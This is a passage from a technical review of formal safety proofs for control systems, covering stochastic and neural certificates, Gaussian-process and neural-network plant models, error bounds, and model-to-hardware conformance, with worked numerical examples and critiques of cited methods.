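With three state variables, the method proved a 99.9999 per cent probability of staying safe for one task in about 450 seconds, but only 99.99 per cent for another. With four, it proved 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes in 5 of 10 attempts. Using a certificate avoids building a finite model of the plant, but this verifier still has to cover the state space with cells.

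### Certificates in continuous time

The certificates so far apply only at the sampling instants. Neustroev and colleagues produced the first formally verified neural certificates for random systems in continuous time. The expected change per step becomes an expected rate of change, which mathematicians call the generator. For one state variable with drift f and noise strength g, the generator of V is

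f·V′ + ½·g²·V″.

The second term is the effect of noise on the average of a curved function, and it has no counterpart in ordinary calculus. If V is at most α at the start and at least β at unsafe states, and the generator stays below a negative constant outside the goal, the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − α/β.

Neustroev and colleagues tested the method on two systems with two state variables each. For a pendulum with a neural controller, a check took 15 seconds on average, and training needed about three checks. They also give a probability that the plant stays in the goal set permanently once it has settled there. Their theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. In their pendulum equation, the noise has constant strength and would eventually push the pendulum out of any bounded region, so only the reach-avoid part of the guarantee is sound for that system.

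Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the verifier's bounds into the training objective, so that once the training loss reaches zero, the certificate is proved. They tested this on geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise is proportional to the state, and proved a reach-avoid probability of 95 per cent with up to five state variables:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
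|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The earlier method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory on problems with three variables. Kong and colleagues trained a controller and a certificate together for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which took about 23 hours.

Checking the conditions at a million random states, instead of throughout the region, took 94 seconds for ten state variables and gave a reach-avoid probability of 99.9994 per cent. But the conditions may fail on up to 0.013 per cent of the sampled region, and the plant may pass through those states. That probability is proved only if the conditions hold there too.

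### Does a safe plant always have a certificate?

When a search for a certificate fails, the plant may be unsafe or the search may be too limited. Cao and colleagues show that success can also depend on which conditions the certificate must satisfy. One common approach uses two functions, one to bound the chance of ever leaving the safe set and another to guarantee progress towards the goal. The first is no use for the vehicle with Gaussian noise, because the vehicle is certain to leave the safe set eventually. Another set of conditions uses a single function whose expected value must not fall until the plant reaches the goal or becomes unsafe. If the plant is certain to do one or the other, such a function exists exactly when the reach-avoid probability is high enough.

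*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a similar result for continuous time. If the true reach-avoid probability is strictly above the required level from every start, a polynomial certificate exists. If the plant's equations are also polynomial, searching through increasing degrees will eventually find one, although the degree may be too high for a computer to handle. The theorem requires a bounded safe set, smooth boundaries and noise that acts in every direction. It doesn't apply to the pendulum above, because the pendulum's noise acts only on the angular velocity.

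Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many training algorithms estimate a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state, discounted by a factor γ per step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward for reaching the goal, 1/(1 − γ) minus the exact value function is a supermartingale certificate. This works because the value rises on average as the plant approaches the goal.

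The theorem applies only if the controller reaches the goal with probability 1 and within a bounded average time, so it can't be used to prove a probability such as 95 per cent. The guaranteed fall per step can also be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and an average of up to 100 steps to the goal, the fall is about 0.004 on a scale that runs to 100. A learned value function could easily have larger errors, so a verifier would still have to check it. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly.

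*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of more complex behaviour, such as returning to a region again and again.

### What if the noise distribution is wrong?

Engineers can rarely measure a noise distribution well enough to justify a figure such as 99.9999 per cent. Suppose a rare gust would make the vehicle fail. An engineer would need about 30 million independent steps without such a gust to show with 95 per cent confidence that gusts cause failure in at most one in a million ten-step runs. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the plant's dynamics to future work.

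An engineer can allow for some of this doubt with an ambiguity set, which is a set of possible noise distributions. The guarantee then has to hold for the worst distribution in the set. The proof with V = x² already works this way, because it covers every distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 0.03. The pushes don't have to be independent, as long as these limits hold at every step, whatever happened before.

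A steady crosswind is still outside this set because its mean isn't 0. If the engineer drops the zero-mean requirement and assumes only that the root-mean-square push is at most 0.03 at every step, the expected rise in V increases from 0.0009 to at most 0.0012. The bound on the ten-step risk rises from 0.1 to 0.133, and the proof now covers a constant crosswind of 0.03.

Another kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the assumed one. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the reach-avoid example, V = x²/0.01 has a slope of at most 60 up to the safety limit, and an engineer can cap V at 9 beyond the limit without invalidating the proof. Moving the noise by an average of r then raises the expected value of V by at most 60r. Since the expected value falls by at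 least 0.0975 per step under the assumed distribution, the guarantee of 0.889 still holds for r up to 0.0016, or about 5 per cent of the noise's standard deviation.

Finite models can also account for an ambiguity set by widening the range of each transition probability to cover every distribution in the set. The engineer still has to justify its size.

### Recovering a guarantee after a change

Sometimes the plant changes in one known region after the proof is complete, for example because of a spill on a warehouse floor. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to recover part of the guarantee without knowing the new dynamics there. Let m be the lowest value of the old certificate V in the affected region. If m is at least 1, the guarantee that remains is

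ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

We count any entry into the region as a failure. V starts at 1 or less, so by Ville's inequality the plant enters the region before reaching the goal with probability at most 1/m. In the reach-avoid example, suppose oil covers the lane wherever |x| is at least 0.2. V is at least 4 there, so the guarantee falls from 0.889 to 0.75. If the oil starts at |x| = 0.1, V is only 1 at its edge and the guarantee falls to zero.

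Lutz and colleagues prove that this formula gives the best guarantee the old certificate can support without information about the new dynamics, because the plant might never leave the region once inside. An engineer who knows what has changed, or can train a new certificate, may be able to prove a better guarantee.

The experiments used a simulated robot that moves between nine rooms. On one route between neighbouring rooms, the guaranteed probability fell from 0.88 to 0.70 when a room off the route became unpredictable. Across 63 combinations of task and affected room, training a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, while VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computation. Where the original certificate had high values everywhere outside the starting and goal rooms, VeRecycle recovered an average guarantee of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for training from scratch. Most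 of the original certificates did not meet this condition. Across all the tasks, retraining from the old certificate gave better guarantees than VeRecycle but took much more computation.

The method is also useful for choosing a new route. In one example, a robot crossed the building using a separate controller for each move between rooms, and the guarantee for the whole trip was the product of the moves' guarantees. After a spill, the guarantee for the original route dropped to zero. A shortest-path search using the recovered guarantees found another route with a guarantee of at least 33 per cent, without retraining.

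VeRecycle works only if the dynamics have changed in a known region and stayed the same everywhere else. Worn tyres or a heavier load would affect the robot in every room, including the one where it starts, so the method would recover no guarantee.

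## What can be proved when the plant model is a Gaussian process?

Engineers who model a plant as a Gaussian process can prove a controller safe with a chosen confidence, provided they know a limit on how rough the plant's true equation is. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It suits plants whose equations nobody can write down, because engineers only have to specify how similar the plant's behaviour is in nearby states. The roughness limit is the weak point of these proofs because measurements cannot confirm it.

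### Predictions with error bars

Suppose the example vehicle follows x(k+1) = x(k) + g(x(k)) + u(k) + w(k), where the unknown function g contains everything that the model with a = 1 leaves out. Each recorded step then gives one noisy reading of g. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review how engineers learn such a function. They first choose a kernel, which sets how closely the values of g at two offsets are related. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel:

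k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

Here s is the typical size of g, and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which g changes noticeably. For readings y at offsets X, with noise variance v, the prediction at a new offset x has this mean and variance:

μ(x) = k(x, X)·(K + v·I)⁻¹·y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)·(K + v·I)⁻¹·k(X, x)

K contains the kernel values for all pairs of recorded offsets. The mean and variance are called posterior because they take the data into account. The standard deviation σ is small near the data points and grows with distance from them. With s = ℓ = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a single reading at 0, σ is 0.10 there, 0.80 one unit away and 1.00 three units away, where the reading no longer helps.

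For a safety proof, the engineer needs a multiplier β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for every x at once.

### Two justifications for the bound

One justification is to assume that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Then g lies within 3σ of the mean with 99.7 per cent probability at any single offset, but a bound that holds at all offsets at once needs a larger multiple of σ. A real plant, however, has one fixed g, and *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (2021) points out that the posterior distribution alone does not give a guaranteed error bound for a fixed function.

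The alternative is to assume that g belongs to the kernel's function space, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains weighted sums of kernels centred at different points, and their limits. Each function in it has a norm, which is larger for functions that are bigger or change more abruptly. If the norm of g is at most B, the only remaining chance is in the noise of the recordings. For n state variables and Gaussian noise, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

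β = B + √(2·(γ + 1 + ln(n/δ))).

γ is the maximum information gain, the most one could learn about g from the given number of readings. It rises with the number of readings and falls with the noise. For one state variable and 95 per cent confidence, β would be 2.83 even if B and γ were both zero, and it is 5.24 with B = 1 and γ = 5. Scampicchio and colleagues note that engineers typically choose β by rule of thumb.

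For kernels like the squared exponential, an engineer cannot consistently assume both that the plant is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that its norm in the kernel's function space has a finite bound B. A function drawn from the process lies outside that space with probability 1.

### The error as a disturbance

Suppose the controller cancels the predicted μ(x) and then applies −0.5x as before. The prediction error acts as an extra push of up to β·σ(x). With β = 3 and σ = 0.02, this adds 0.06 to the wind's 0.1, so the bound on |x| becomes 0.16/0.5 = 0.32 and the proof fails. Halving σ, which takes roughly four times as many readings at the same offsets, lowers the bound to 0.26, and the proof succeeds. With β = 5.24, σ would have to be below about 0.0095 for the proof to succeed.

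The extra push depends on the state, so the engineer doesn't need good data everywhere. If σ is at most 0.01 wherever |x| ≤ 0.26, and β is 3, a vehicle that starts in this range never leaves it, no matter how uncertain the model is outside it. This holds for any number of steps, because a g that satisfies the bound satisfies it at every step.

### Finite models and barrier certificates

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, use the error bound to set the probability ranges in an interval Markov model. For each cell of the state space, they compute the region to which the posterior mean sends it, and the largest σ in the cell. They then compare that region with each possible destination:

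- If the region lies inside the destination cell, at least ε from its edge, the transition has a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the value for which β·σ equals ε.
- If the region misses the destination by at least ε, the probability is at most δ.
- If the region crosses the edge, the range is 0 to 1, which says nothing.

A model checker then sorts the cells into those from which the plant meets its specification, those from which it doesn't, and those it can't decide.

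The plant here has no random disturbances, so the ranges express uncertainty about its equation. The finite model counts that uncertainty again at every step, so it can understate how safe the plant is. If each step is safe with 99 per cent confidence, multiplying over ten steps gives only 90.4 per cent, whereas a single bound on g that holds with 99 per cent confidence would cover all ten.

Barrier certificates, which bound the expected rise of a function of the state, can also use the error bound. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, require the condition to hold for every next state within the predicted mean plus or minus the error. They tighten the bound by treating the effect of bounded noise separately from the error that would remain without noise. They also try deep kernels, which pass the state through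 a trained neural network first. The table gives average errors and 95 per cent bounds over 10,000 test points:

| Simulated plant | Kernel | Actual error | New bound | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two state variables | Squared exponential | 0.06 | 0.57 | 7.53 |
| Linear, two state variables | Deep | 0.04 | 0.15 | 3.66 |
| Car, five state variables | Squared exponential | 0.51 | 5.60 | 22.63 |
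| Car, five state variables | Deep | 0.06 | 0.46 | 6.82 |

For a simulated pendulum with a trained controller, Reed and colleagues' new bound gave a 99.9 per cent probability of staying safe for ten steps, with 95 per cent confidence. An earlier worst-case bound gave a probability of zero. Reed and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound, which gave 92.3 per cent for one step and therefore about 23 per cent for ten.

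The 99.9 per cent figure needs some caution because the new bound, as Reed and colleagues state it, holds with 95 per cent probability at each state separately, while the earlier bound in the table holds for all states at once. A certificate relies on every state in the safe set, so the chance that the bound fails at one or more of them can be well above 5 per cent. Reed and colleagues' worst-case bound doesn't have this problem.

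### The same error at every step

Many controllers that plan with a Gaussian process treat its error as independent random noise at each step, which can understate the risk. Under that assumption, an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 would make the vehicle's offset settle to a standard deviation of 0.023. But g is a fixed function, and with a long length scale its error is nearly the same at all nearby offsets. A constant error e moves the vehicle to an offset of 2e, so the offset's standard deviation is 0.04.

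Assuming the worst-case model error at every step is safe but can give very loose bounds, as can treating a constant parameter as time-varying. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* by sampling complete functions from the posterior. Each function represents one plausible plant and stays fixed for the whole run. If at least one is within ε of the true g everywhere, the real path stays inside a tube around that function's simulated path, and the tube has to cover only ε and the disturbance. The reachable set is the union of all the tubes because it is not known which sampled function is close to g.

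Let p be a lower bound on the chance that a single draw is within ε of g. To have a close function with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of draws must be at least

N = ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − p).

For 99 per cent confidence, p = 0.05 requires 104 draws and p = 0.000001 requires 5.3 million. The value of p depends on B, the data and the "small-ball probability", which is the chance that a function drawn from the prior Gaussian process stays within ε of zero. With the squared exponential kernel, the number of draws N grows faster than any power of 1/ε as ε shrinks.

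Prajapat and colleagues simulated a car making an evasive manoeuvre. Using 45 noise-free readings and up to 20 million draws, they computed useful reachable sets for 51 steps. An earlier method, which allows for the worst error at each step independently, gave extremely large sets within 14 steps. For a simulated pendulum, 70 draws were enough for 99.9 per cent confidence, but each plan update took about 105 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, seven times the pendulum's control period. In both examples, the number of draws was based on a small-ball probability estimated from samples, so neither is a complete proof.

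### Shielding and safe reinforcement learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a Gaussian process to protect a plant while a neural network learns to control it. Before each action, a shield predicts whether a simple backup controller could still return the plant to a known safe set after the action. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

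By the end of training, the shielded controller was safe in all test runs on ten simulated tasks, compared with theoretical guarantees of 90 to 99 per cent. On one obstacle course, a common learning algorithm without a shield was never safe. The shielded controller sometimes performed worse, though. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole and reach a target speed, it earned an average reward of 31, while an unshielded controller earned 152 and was safe 98 per cent of the time.

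The guarantee has several gaps. Safety violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data. The theorem assumes that the error bound already holds and that the predicted states are close to Gaussian. It also assumes that the engineer starts with a backup controller and a verified safe set, which requires considerable knowledge of a plant that is supposed to be unknown. The shield also sizes its prediction regions with a formula for a single variable. With four state variables, as in the pole-balancing task, a region meant to miss the state once in 100,000 times would miss it about once in 900. On a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the network never controlled the robot.

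Vignola and colleagues draw functions as Prajapat and colleagues do, and let a network learn only controllers that are safe on all of them. In two simulated tasks, their method met the safety limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the posterior mean violated it in both. The limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, so it doesn't guarantee that the plant avoids every unsafe state. The theorem can also require an impractical number of functions, about 200 million with four state variables and B = 3, even before counting the small-ball probability. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer work in practice. They also ran the method on a real race car, but with a group of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process, so that trial doesn't test the theorem.

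### Where does the norm bound come from?

In Vignola and colleagues' set-up, the starting model can be a simulator. B is then a bound on the gap between the simulator and the real plant, so assuming a value for B means assuming a limit on the sim-to-real gap.

Measurements can show that B is too small, but they cannot confirm that it is large enough, because g could have a sharp bump between two readings. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm, and proposes extrapolating from how quickly the fitted function converges as data accumulate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates B by comparing the data with randomly generated functions. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the true function resembles them.

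Jackson and colleagues give B as the largest absolute value of the function divided by the square root of the smallest kernel value on the region. This formula is wrong in general. For example, with the kernel s = ℓ = 1 on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, the function k(x, 0.1) − k(x, −0.1) has a largest value of 0.0198 and the smallest kernel value is 0.980, so the formula gives 0.020. The true norm is √(2 − 2 × 0.980), or about 0.2, ten times larger. A proof that takes B from this formula may therefore be invalid. Reed and colleagues also rely on the formula when they argue that a deep kernel needs no larger B, which weakens the case for their tightest bounds.

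*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) tests how often error bounds fail by generating functions whose norm is known. Such a test can check the mathematics, but an engineer can't use it to find the norm of a real plant. The paper also warns that how the functions are generated can favour certain shapes and make a bound look better than it is.

### Fitted kernels and sudden changes

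The theorems take the kernel as given, but engineers usually fit its parameters to the data by choosing the values that make the readings most probable. The search for these values can end at a poor local optimum. An engineer who overestimates the length scale ℓ gets error bars that are much too narrow. With one exact reading and s = 1, σ at a distance of 0.2 from it is about 0.20 if ℓ = 1, but 0.80 if ℓ = 0.2.

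*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for the hyperparameters and derives an error bound that accounts for every value in that region. In the paper's tests, this bound did better than those from standard and fully Bayesian Gaussian processes. The engineer still has to choose the right family of kernels.

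Contact and friction are harder. The squared exponential kernel's function space contains only very smooth functions, but dry friction reverses direction abruptly, and a foot hitting the ground changes a robot's speed almost instantly. Functions in this space can approximate any continuous function closely, but the approximation may have a very large norm. With ℓ = 1 and s = 1, a function that changes by 0.1 over a distance of 0.001 has a norm of at least 100. β is then over 100 too, and the vehicle's proof would need σ below 0.0005.

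*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) avoids the norm bound by estimating the probability distribution of the next state directly from recorded transitions, then building an interval Markov model from the estimate. The method doesn't require the noise to be additive or bounded, and it allows distributions with extreme outliers. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes how the estimates converge as data accumulate and gives no firm error bound for a particular set of recordings. With n recordings and d state variables, the error shrinks as n^(−1/(3+d)), so halving it takes 32 times as much data for two state variables and 128 times as much for four.

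## What can be proved when the plant model is a neural network?

When the plant model is a neural network, engineers can prove that the closed loop formed by the network and its controller is safe. The proof covers the physical plant only if they can also bound the network's prediction error. An ordinary network returns only a prediction, without even the error bar that a Gaussian process provides.

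Engineers train neural networks to model a system's dynamics when the equations are unavailable or would take too much work to derive. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) gives soft robots as an example. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses networks for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Networks also simulate long runs quickly, which helps when a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a lot of training data.

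### Composing the two networks

If N is the plant network and π the controller network, the closed loop is

x(k+1) = N(x(k), π(x(k))),

which is itself a network. A verifier such as CROWN can therefore enclose the next state in a box directly, without a separate step for the plant's equations.

To cover T steps, the verifier can bound the reachable states with a new box at each step, or chain T copies of the loop into one deep network and bound that. Going step by step takes less computation, but each new box discards the relationships between the state variables. Chaining the copies keeps those relationships but needs much more memory.

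*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) bounds the states the plant can reach at each step with a box, computing each box from the previous one, and penalises large boxes during training. Two of the controllers drove a simulated vehicle in almost the same way, but the one trained with the stronger penalty had much smaller boxes. In another run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the vehicle could never leave the step-22 box once it had entered. The plants had known equations, but the calculation also works when the plant model is a neural network.

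### Barriers for network dynamics

Mazouz and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the combined network and look for a stochastic barrier. They scale the barrier to be at least 1 in unsafe states, so the earlier bound on the risk over N steps becomes η + βN, where η bounds the barrier's starting value and β bounds its expected increase per step. To find the barrier, they divide the safe set into cells, bound the network's output in each cell and search for a polynomial of degree 4.

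If the bound is too low, they add a correction to the state in the cells that need it. This assumes that the engineer knows how the correction affects the plant. The table gives the results for the finest division into cells:

| Simulated plant | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Proved safety | Time | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 0.995 | 26 s | not needed |
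| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 0.492 | 6 min | 0.951 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 × 128 | 0.599 | 3.7 h | 0.985 |
| Husky, a wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 0.384 | 6.7 h | 0.951 |
| Husky | 5 | 1 × 512 | 0 | 2.9 h | 0.951 |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 0.088 | 26 min | 0.951 |

These probabilities are weaker than they look, because the published values of β fit the formula only for a single step (N = 1). For the pole on a cart, β is 0.385, so the same barrier would guarantee a probability of only 0.21 over two steps and give no guarantee over three. With the correction, β falls to one in a million for every plant in the table that needed it, and a thousand steps then lower the guaranteed probability by only 0.001.

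Both pendulum rows are for the same pendulum, but the proved probability is half as high with the deeper network. Deeper networks are harder to bound tightly, so a low probability may be due more to the choice of network than to the plant.

Later work replaces the polynomial with a simpler function. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026), a software toolbox, includes barriers that are constant within each cell, so they can be found by linear programming. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) finds a piecewise barrier and a controller together, also by linear programming, and allows noise that doesn't simply add to the next state.

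### Training a controller for a longer proof

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) prove worst-case safety over a fixed number of steps. They first train the controller until the verifier can prove one step safe, then two, and so on. Starting regions that came close to failing stay in the training set, so that later training doesn't undo earlier proofs.

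They cut long horizons into segments. Within each segment they chain copies of the loop, and at each boundary they start from a new box. In the lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25. If some starting states still fail, they train extra controllers for those states and choose a controller based on where the run starts. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, a single controller covered 74.7 per cent of the starting region, and several together covered all of it.

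| Task | State variables | Neurons in each of two layers of the plant network | Verified steps | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles in a vehicle | 4 | 10 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

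The comparison is with methods that did not train their controllers to be easy to verify. The horizons are also short in real time. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. The controllers did stay safe for 500 steps in tests from ten million sampled starting states, but these tests are not a proof. In lane following, safety came with a lower average reward, 214 compared with 383 for the best of the other methods.

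By 2026, reachability tools could handle much larger systems. Shen and Chou limit the polynomials in their calculation to a fixed size so a graphics card can process many candidate plans at once. They report evaluating their method with up to 72 state variables, and their planner also pushed the block on hardware.

### How far is the network from the plant?

None of these three methods bounds the error of the plant network. Wu and colleagues assume that the network is the plant's exact equation. In their experiments, the network has 12 to 32 neurons and approximates known equations, but they give no bound on the approximation error.

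For the Husky, Mazouz and colleagues trained one network on data from a physics simulator and another as the controller. They then trained a third network to imitate the first two combined, and verified the third. Each step can introduce errors, and the simulator has errors too. These errors recur every time the system visits the same state, so, as with a Gaussian process, independent random noise in the model doesn't account for them.

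Shen and Chou represent sensing errors, model errors and disturbances together as a box around the starting state. The box accounts for an initial error but not for one that recurs at each step. For the example vehicle with u = −0.5x, a starting error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025, whereas a model error of 0.1 at every step can build up to 0.2. Replanning from a fresh measurement limits the build-up, but the plant's state can still fall outside the predicted sets.

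### Average error and worst error

Engineers usually judge a plant network by its average error on test data, which can be tiny even if the network is dangerously wrong in one place. Suppose a rut in the road throws the example vehicle 0.2 further out whenever its offset is between 0.097 and 0.103, and the network models the rest of the road perfectly but omits the rut.

If test offsets are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, the rut affects 1 per cent of them, and the root mean squared error is √(0.01 × 0.2²) = 0.02. An engineer who adds 0.02 to the pushes of 0.1 gets a bound of 0.12/0.5 = 0.24, which is within the safety limit of 0.3, so the proof succeeds. But one push takes the vehicle from 0 to 0.1, into the rut, and a second takes it to 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35, past the limit. A test with 100 random offsets has a 37 per cent chance of missing the rut.

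Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) report a real case of this in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*. Their network predicts 50 future states of a simple system with two state variables, and its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. That figure alone is consistent with errors above 0.1 in up to a fifth of the validation outputs, since 0.002/0.1² = 0.2. In 162.6 seconds, their verifier proved that the error stays within 0.1 on 99.03 per cent of the domain and found 29 counterexamples elsewhere.

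The 29 counterexamples come from only two starting points, each of which produced errors at several times in the predicted run. Both starting points lie near a corner of the domain, where training data are often sparse. An engineer could train more on the corners, accept a larger error there, or keep the plant out of the uncertified cells.

### Certifying the error against known equations

To certify a network, Mathiesen and colleagues need a bound ε on its error at every point of the domain, which a worst-case proof can then include as a disturbance. The verifier works as follows:

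1. Divide the domain into boxes.
2. In each box, replace the plant's equation with a linear function and bound the remainder, using the equation's derivatives.
3. Ask a network verifier whether the network could differ from the equation by more than ε, given the linear function and its remainder.
4. If the verifier finds such a point, check it in the original equation. If the error there really exceeds ε, record a counterexample. Otherwise the linear function was too crude, so split the box and repeat.

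On ten benchmark systems, this method certified every network with three layers of 64 neurons. The largest system, a spacecraft with five state variables and two commands, took 95 seconds. An earlier method timed out after an hour on eight of the ten systems.

Someone who already has the equations may still want a ReLU network, because it consists of linear pieces, which are easier to analyse than the equations. The proof then has to include both the equations' own error and the network's deviation from them. If the example vehicle's equation is off by up to 0.02 and the network differs from the equation by up to 0.03, the total disturbance is 0.15 and the bound on |x| is 0.3, with no margin left.

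This approach needs something whose output the verifier can bound over a whole box, but that doesn't have to be a set of equations. Mathiesen and colleagues also certified that a network with 66,947 parameters stays within 0.6 of one with 4.2 million, which took 89 hours. A plant known only from measurements provides noisy readings at separate points, and without a further assumption it could do anything between them.

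### Lipschitz constants and dense data

That further assumption can be the plant's Lipschitz constant, which also set the margin between recordings in the matrix-zonotope method. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this constant to account for a network's error when proving string stability for platoons of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids. String stability means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

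They compare the network with the plant on a grid of points with spacing Δ. If the largest error on the grid is ε̂, the error anywhere is at most

ε = ε̂ + ½·(L_f + L_N)·|Δ|,

where L_f and L_N are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the network, and |Δ| is the diagonal of a grid cell. This holds because no point is more than half a diagonal from the grid.

Each vehicle has a certificate V that must satisfy a decrease condition. The next value of V must not exceed a weighted sum of the current values for the vehicle and its neighbours, plus an allowance for disturbances, and the weights must add up to less than 1. Zhou and colleagues require an extra margin of L_V·ε when a verifier checks this condition on the neural network, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. An error of up to ε in the network's predicted next state changes V by at most L_V·ε, so the condition also holds for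 the real plant.

For the example vehicle with V = |x|, suppose L_f = 1.2, L_N = 1 and the grid spacing is 0.02. Even if the network has no error at the grid points, ε is 0.022, and the bound on |x| rises from 0.2 to 0.244.

The theorem as stated has a problem at the equilibrium. With no disturbance, every V there is zero, so the margin would require the next value to be negative, which is impossible. A sound version would have to exclude a region around the equilibrium, and would then show only that the vehicles settle close to it.

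The method also needs a lot of data. The grid covers the vehicle's state, its neighbours' states and the disturbance, and the engineer needs the true next state at every grid point. Five such coordinates with 100 values each give 10 billion points. The engineer can set a disturbance such as a gust of wind to a chosen value in a simulator, but not on a test drive. Zhou and colleagues can compute L_N and L_V, but they assume that L_f is known from physics. The rut would violate any such assumption because the next offset jumps at its edges, and the whole rut could fall between the points of a grid with a spacing of 0.02.

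In simulations with a slow, strong disturbance, the original controller let speed errors grow by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, while the trained controller kept the factor at 0.993. For a platoon of 50 vehicles, training and verification took about 18 minutes because vehicles with the same role could share a certificate. Without sharing, they did not finish in four hours. Sharing certificates directly requires the vehicles to have identical dynamics. A separate theorem allows some variation, such as different parameter values within a known range, if the certificates are convex.

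### Error bounds from held-out data

An engineer without a Lipschitz constant can use conformal prediction to estimate the error from held-out recordings. Ma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2024 work on verified reinforcement learning, drop that work's assumption that the plant network is exact. They weight the errors at different time steps to keep the bounds tight, and add another statistical bound to account for the unknown distribution of starting states.

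This requires no equations or smoothness, and the plant may be random. But a 95 per cent bound can leave out the rut or a rare gust, and it may fail for a new controller that often holds the vehicle near an offset of 0.1.

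## When does a proof about a model carry over to the hardware?

A proof about a model carries over to the hardware if the model allows everything the hardware can do. How closely the two have to match depends on what the proof claims. For a proof that a brake's pressure stays below a limit, the model has to allow every pressure the real brake can reach. For a proof that the pressure stays up once it has risen, the model also has to match the order of events. Engineers call this kind of match conformance, and *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares several versions of it.

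### Three conformance relations

Suppose engineers give the hardware and the model the same planned commands. The outputs are the quantities that the sensors measure, and a trace is the sequence of outputs in one run. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff define three relations, from weakest to strongest:

| Relation | Requirement | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | At each step, the model's reachable set contains every output the hardware can produce | Safety limits on outputs |
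| Trace conformance | The model can reproduce every output trace of the hardware from start to finish | Also claims about the order of outputs over time |
| Simulation conformance | The model can reproduce the states together with the outputs | Also claims about states |

A pendulum shows the difference between the first two. It hangs at rest with its motor off, and a single disturbance at the start shifts its angle by either a or −a. The angle is the same at the next step because the pendulum has not yet picked up speed. The reachable set is therefore {−a, a} at both steps, but the only possible traces are (a, a) and (−a, −a). The trace (a, −a) is spurious because no run produces it, even though each of its values is reachable at its step.

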